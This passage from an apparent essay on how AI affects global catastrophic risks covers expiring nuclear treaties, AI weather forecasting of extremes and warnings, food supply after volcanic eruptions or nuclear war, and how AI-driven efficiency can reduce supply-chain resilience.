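The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Gulf Today (2026) reports that Trump did not respond to a Russian offer to keep to the limits for another year. Some American politicians argued that an extension would make it harder for the United States to respond to China's nuclear build-up.

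Perry World House names China's nuclear build-up and Russia's war in Ukraine as the key obstacles to extending the treaty. Satellite images showed China building hundreds of new missile silos in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that fear of American AI didn't start the build-up. Such fear could still have added to it since then, which would make AI an indirect obstacle to extending the treaty.

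The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its members ended their 2026 review conference on 22 May without agreeing on a final document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. It was the third review conference in a row to fail. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia blocked the document because it referred to a Ukrainian nuclear power station that Russian troops had occupied. Since the earlier conferences failed without advanced AI, the latest failure is poor evidence that AI is damaging the treaty.

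### Pandemic and climate agreements

In May 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics. They postponed one of the hardest decisions, what countries that share samples of a dangerous pathogen should get in return. Poorer countries want a guaranteed supply of the resulting vaccines, while countries with large drug industries worry about the burden on their companies. The members decided that the agreement would open for signature only after they adopted an annex on that question, and would take effect only after 60 countries ratified it.

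This dispute is much older than advanced AI. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. AI could make the bargaining harder by making genetic data more valuable, since companies can train drug-design models on the data that countries share. The United States stayed out of the agreement for other reasons. In January 2025 Trump had ordered it to leave the World Health Organization, citing the organisation's handling of Covid-19 and the size of American payments.

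He also ordered a withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement that month. His April 2025 order supporting the coal industry cited the electricity needs of AI data centres, so AI has at least given his government another argument for fossil fuels. But he had first announced a withdrawal from the agreement in 2017, before AI companies used much electricity.

The UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025 ended without a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, although more than 80 countries had asked for one. Oil-producing countries had opposed such plans for decades. In Shenzhen a year later, when the Iran war had driven up energy prices, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised to increase supplies of refined petroleum, in a declaration that does not mention emissions.

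## Natural hazards and society's resilience to shocks

AI can change how many people die in a natural disaster by affecting warning, response and recovery. It does not change how often volcanoes erupt or asteroids approach the Earth. Warning, response and recovery also affect how many people die in a pandemic, or from hunger after a nuclear war.

Unlike most natural hazards, an asteroid impact can be prevented if people find the asteroid early enough. Changing the asteroid's speed by about one centimetre per second ten years before impact could make it miss Earth, but one year before impact the change would have to be roughly ten times as large. AI that spots asteroids sooner in telescope images would therefore make them easier to deflect.

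AI can help volcanologists anticipate eruptions by detecting ground movement, which often precedes an eruption but can also stop without one. In 2018, Nantheera Anantrasirichai and colleagues used AI to search more than 30,000 satellite radar images of over 900 volcanoes for this movement. The program picked out about 100 images for experts to check, and at least 39 of them showed real movement.

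### AI weather forecasts

AI's best-measured benefit against natural hazards is in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

The physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. The AI model, AIFS, was trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. It uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Each system produces an ensemble, a set of about 50 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of likely weather. ECMWF launched the AI ensemble in July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025).

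The table combines ECMWF's figures for speed, energy and detail with the accuracy results of Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*.

| Measure | AI model compared with the physics-based one |
|---|---|
| Errors in medium-range forecasts | Typically 5–15% lower |
| Rain and snow | About 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially more accurate |
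| Strength of tropical cyclones | Less accurate, usually too weak |
| Time to produce a forecast | Less than a tenth |
| Energy to produce a forecast | About a thousandth |
| Detail | 31 km grid instead of 9 km |

The AI forecasts rain five days ahead about as well as the older model does four days ahead, which gives an extra day of warning.

These figures are for the first version of AIFS. ECMWF introduced a second version in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026), and its *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the new version scores lower than the first in some areas, notably the Arctic.

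AI weather models like AIFS can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, so a country without a supercomputer could run one. But someone still has to pay for satellites and weather stations, and AIFS relies on the physics-based system to turn their observations into an estimate of the current weather. AIFS is a small, specialised model, so this benefit does not depend on advanced AI.

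### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from past weather, so they might fail when conditions are more extreme than any they learned from. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that three AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind compared with ECMWF's physics-based model.

Each of those models gave a single forecast, which may explain part of the result. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. A model trained to minimise squared error would forecast the average, 39°C, even though there is a 50% chance of a new record.

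An ensemble is a set of forecasts that can show more than one possible outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined record heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for two AI ensembles from Google. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, which closed much of the gap. The AI ensembles still gave better probabilities for extreme heat overall.

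In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year. The AI ensembles mostly beat the physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold, but results for wind were mixed. The most extreme heat category contained only 28 observations, some possibly from the same heatwave. The AI ensembles' advantage in that category came mainly from fewer false alarms. Some rankings also reversed when the researchers checked the forecasts against a different dataset of the actual weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points out that studies also define extreme events differently, which makes their conflicting conclusions hard to compare.

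Neither of the two ensemble studies included ECMWF's own AI ensemble, which has forecast some disasters well and others badly. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that it forecast the temperatures of a French heatwave in April 2025 more accurately than the physics-based ensemble. Both ensembles forecast too little rain for the southern Alps earlier that month, when up to 446 mm fell in a day, and the AI ensemble seemed to be less accurate.

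Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the strongest class. *Hurricane Melissa* (Magnusson and Prates) reports that some physics-based forecasts predicted its rapid strengthening, while the AI ensemble missed it completely. A year later, the AI ensemble predicted the track of Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida, much better than the physics-based ensemble did. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) cites a preliminary analysis in which the physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

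Other AI models may not share the weakness in predicting storm strength. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones was also trained on a database of past cyclones. According to its developers' summary in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, it has an average lead of a day or more over leading operational models in predicting both track and strength.

### Acting on a warning

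Forecasts can help people evacuate before a storm, but they can't stop trees from falling on power lines. Florida and Alabama declared states of emergency and people evacuated before Hurricane Isaias arrived (Associated Press, *Hurricane Isaias approaches Gulf Coast, prompting evacuations*, 2026). The storm still killed at least four people and cut off power to 900,000 customers (Associated Press, *Hurricane Isaias kills at least 4, knocks out power to 900,000*, 2026).

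The value of extra warning also depends on how long people need to leave. Suppose it takes 36 hours to evacuate a coast at a steady rate. With 24 hours' notice, two-thirds of the people get out. With 36 hours, everyone does, and more notice than that doesn't help. If officials spend the extra time deciding whether to order an evacuation, the better forecast makes no difference.

Spain's weather agency issued its highest alert for parts of Valencia on the morning of 29 October 2024. The regional government did not send an emergency message to people's phones until after eight that evening, when many streets were already under water. More than 220 people died. A forecast half a day earlier might have helped, but sending the existing warning to the public sooner would also have helped.

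Bangladesh shows how much preparation can reduce deaths from cyclones. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there. The country then built thousands of shelters and trained volunteers to carry warnings from house to house. In 2007 a similarly strong cyclone killed about 3,400. Better forecasts also helped, but none of this required AI.

The UN disaster agency's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (UNDRR, 2025) finds that disaster mortality is nearly six times lower in countries with more comprehensive warning systems. Warnings probably don't account for the whole difference, because these countries may also have stronger buildings and better hospitals. By November 2026, 136 countries reported having a system that covers several hazards, 17 more than in March 2025, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026).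 Major gaps remained in the most vulnerable countries. Cheap AI forecasts could help there if someone also pays for sirens, shelters and transport.

### When an eruption cuts harvests

Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of a volcanic eruption this century on the scale of Indonesia's Tambora eruption in 1815 at about one in six. Such an eruption would send sulphur gas high into the atmosphere, where it would form particles that reflect sunlight for a year or two. After Tambora, summer frosts struck New England in 1816 and harvests failed across much of western Europe.

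Smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could block much more sunlight. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger, if countries stopped trading food.

Farmers could respond to the cold by replacing maize and rice with hardier crops such as potatoes and barley. AI could compare crops for each district and advise farmers by phone in their own language. But a hectare of potatoes needs about two tonnes of seed potatoes, so planting an extra 100,000 hectares would use 200,000 tonnes of potatoes that people could otherwise eat.

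AI weather models would be less reliable in the climate that follows an eruption as large as Tambora's. ECMWF's AI ensemble was trained on weather data since 1979, and no eruption in that period dimmed the sun as much. Farmers also choose crops months ahead, but the experimental AI forecasts in ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reach only six weeks. Governments would therefore still need physics-based climate models.

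Allocating food would matter as much as growing it. The world's grain stocks equal about 30% of a year's use, and livestock eat more than a third of the grain used each year. Suppose the eruption cuts harvests by 20% for two years, a total shortfall of 40% of a year's use. Cutting animal feed each year by an amount equal to 15% of total grain use would cover 30 of those 40 percentage points, and a third of the stocks would cover the other 10. People would eat less meat and milk, but there would be enough grain.

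An importing country could still starve. If it normally grows 40% of the grain it needs, the eruption reduces that to 32%. Stocks might cover another 15%, leaving it with less than half of what it needs unless it can import more. AI could estimate harvests from satellite images and plan shipments, and reliable estimates might persuade exporters that they could spare some grain, but AI could not make them sell. In 2008 the price of rice roughly tripled within months, despite a record world harvest, because exporters such as India and Vietnam restricted sales and importers rushed to buy. Even if exporters were willing to sell, getting the grain to shops would require working ports and enough public order for lorries to get through.

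### Food without normal farming

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit, studies foods that people could produce with little sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar from wood and protein from bacteria. Florian Ulrich Jehn and colleagues, several of them from ALLFED, estimated in 2024 that seaweed farms could expand within 9 to 14 months of a nuclear war to supply the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs. Much of the seaweed would have to go to animal feed and fuel, because it contains too much iodine for people to eat in large amounts.

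*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which the United States loses all its farming. One of the most scalable replacements would be bacteria that live on natural gas. Companies already grow these bacteria, mostly for animal feed. The paper concludes that feeding the country on industrial food seems feasible with some advance warning. Current bacterial protein does not provide complete nutrition, so factories would also have to produce supplements or other foods, which would be possible but difficult.

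AI could help engineers adapt factory designs to each site, look for better strains of bacteria and plan diets around whatever food was available. Nobody has tested how much time this would save. Builders would still need steel, tanks and gas, so plans drawn up in advance and larger food reserves might save more lives than faster design after the disaster. The plan would also be less dependable after a nuclear war than after an eruption, because the war could destroy pipelines and factories.

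### Supply chains with less slack

AI can also leave people less able to cope with a shock. Companies keep spare stock because they can't predict demand exactly. Under the standard formula, the amount they need is proportional to their forecasting errors, so AI that halves those errors lets a company halve its spare stock without running out more often in a normal year.

Suppose a chain of pharmacies reduces its spare insulin from ten days' supply to five. If a port closure then stops deliveries for eight days, the spare insulin runs out three days before the port reopens, whereas the old stock would have lasted. The formula for setting spare stock leaves out this danger because it relies on ordinary variation in demand, and port closures are rare.

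After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, Toyota had suppliers hold two to six months' worth of computer chips. When chips ran short in early 2021, it kept producing cars while several rivals cut output, though the shortage reached Toyota later that year. Most companies have little reason to pay for such stockpiles, since much of the benefit goes to their customers, but governments can require them. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of net imports. No similar international rule covers grain.

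### Services that fail together

Government agencies, food companies, hospitals and banks that share an AI supplier can all lose their systems at the same time. They also depend on the same electricity and communications networks. On 28 April 2025 a blackout across Spain and Portugal stopped trains and disrupted card payments and phone networks. Most people had power again by the next morning. In a longer blackout, a delivery company that planned its routes with AI in a distant data centre might be unable to send out its lorries even if they still had fuel. Engineers who relied on AI to restart the grid might be unable to use it if it ran on grid power.

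AI systems can cause a shortage even when each one works as intended. If every grain importer used similar software, a volcanic eruption could lead all of them to order an extra three months of wheat imports at the same time. The poorest countries would then be unable to pay the resulting price.

Differences between the parts of a system help it recover, sometimes by accident. In June 2017 a cyberattack disabled the shipping company Maersk's computers and destroyed nearly every copy of the data it needed to rebuild its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. An efficient system that kept every office always connected could have lost that copy too.

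### Better response, weaker recovery

These gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a natural hazard has the same probabilities as the invented pandemic in the earlier example of three layers of defence. There is a 10% chance that it occurs, a 20% chance that the response fails if it does, and a 5% chance that society never recovers if the response fails, which gives an overall risk of 0.1%. AI cannot change the chance that the hazard occurs, but it can change the chances that the response fails and that society never recovers.

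| Invented case | Response fails | No recovery | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of one without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| AI improves the response | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| AI also makes recovery harder | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Lost slack also weakens the response | 15% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.15% |

In the third row, the harder recovery cancels the gain from the better response, leaving the existential risk unchanged. AI would still have halved the chance of a global catastrophe, which could save a vast number of lives.

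The third row could also occur without any loss of resilience. Suppose half of the failed responses lead to milder catastrophes, from which society always recovers, and half lead to severe ones, with a 10% chance of no recovery. The average chance of no recovery after a failed response is then 5%. If AI prevents all the milder catastrophes and none of the severe ones, response failures fall to 10%, but the chance of no recovery after a failure rises to 10% because only severe catastrophes remain.

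A government could run an exercise simulating a month without AI services, phone networks or imports to find out how long food and medicine would last.
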